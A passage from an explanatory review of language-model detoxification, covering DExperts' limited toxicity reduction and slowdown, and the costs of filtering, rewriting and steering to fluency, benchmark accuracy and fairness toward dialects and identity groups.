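DExperts reduced toxicity on all four models but left much of it, except perhaps on Falcon. These figures are based on the worst of 25 continuations for each prompt, so they look far worse than the 1.5%. If every prompt carried the same risk, GPT2-XL's share of toxic continuations would have fallen only from about 3.1% to 2.6%. Detoxify scored the continuations, and it too may miss polite stereotypes, so the figures may mainly reflect continuations that became openly toxic. The obvious next step would be to have people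 rate the continuations.

The slowdown on ToxiGen is probably due mostly to a longer length limit. The limit is 1.5 times as long, and the average time is 1.6 times as long. The replication study instead suggests a "double penalty", in which DExperts spends more time on difficult prompts and still fails, but the method does the same calculation for every token, toxic or not. The tenfold slowdown on the first dataset is a more serious problem for a chatbot. Running three models of the same size instead of one should take roughly three times as long, so more efficient code could probably remove much of the delay.

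### Costs to fluency, dialects and identity groups

Lower toxicity often comes with worse writing, even when the method targets tokens. Shao and colleagues' full method, which picks from versions generated at several settings, cut GPT2-XL's toxicity probability from 0.54 to 0.18. But the model's perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and its writing became more repetitive, with the variety of its three-word sequences falling by half. Its knowledge changed less, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, falling only from 31.8% to 30.8%.

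Welbl and colleagues found similar drawbacks with a whole-text signal. Their strictest filter left only 22% of the training documents, and the resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as badly as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. A toxicity classifier built on its hidden states was also slightly worse, with an F1 of 0.73 compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered model. Raters still found its continuations about as grammatical and comprehensible as the unfiltered model's.

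Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, although the unfiltered model was already much worse at predicting the former. Predictions also worsened more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and among ethnic groups they worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. The researchers describe the dialect result as consistent with a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues, which found that detoxification can amplify social biases. A likely cause of these differences is that toxicity detectors are biased against text by and about these groups.

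A small average loss doesn't rule out such harm. Suppose a filter checks a model's finished texts and accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering can then reduce the probability of any given text by at most a factor of ε. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the limit is about 0.05, which is small compared with the 0.17 that the strictest data filter added on even the least toxic documents. Yet a filter with ε = 0.01 could reject 99% of all texts that mention women. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small one is not evidence of fairness.

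Later methods cause less of the damage that deleting documents does. Shao and colleagues rewrite hateful posts instead of discarding them, so the topics and some of the content remain in the training data. But the rewriting also removed nonstandard spellings, which could erase features of a dialect along with the insults. Goyal and colleagues steer the model and leave its training data unchanged. Steering at maximum strength hardly changed Gemma's accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, while GPT-2's largest drop was about 6%, on a test of yes-or-no questions. Overall fluency and benchmark accuracy are averages too, so a loss that fell mainly on one dialect or on text about one group would not show up in either. Repeating Welbl and colleagues' comparison by group on a steered model, or on one trained on rewritten posts, would expose such a loss.
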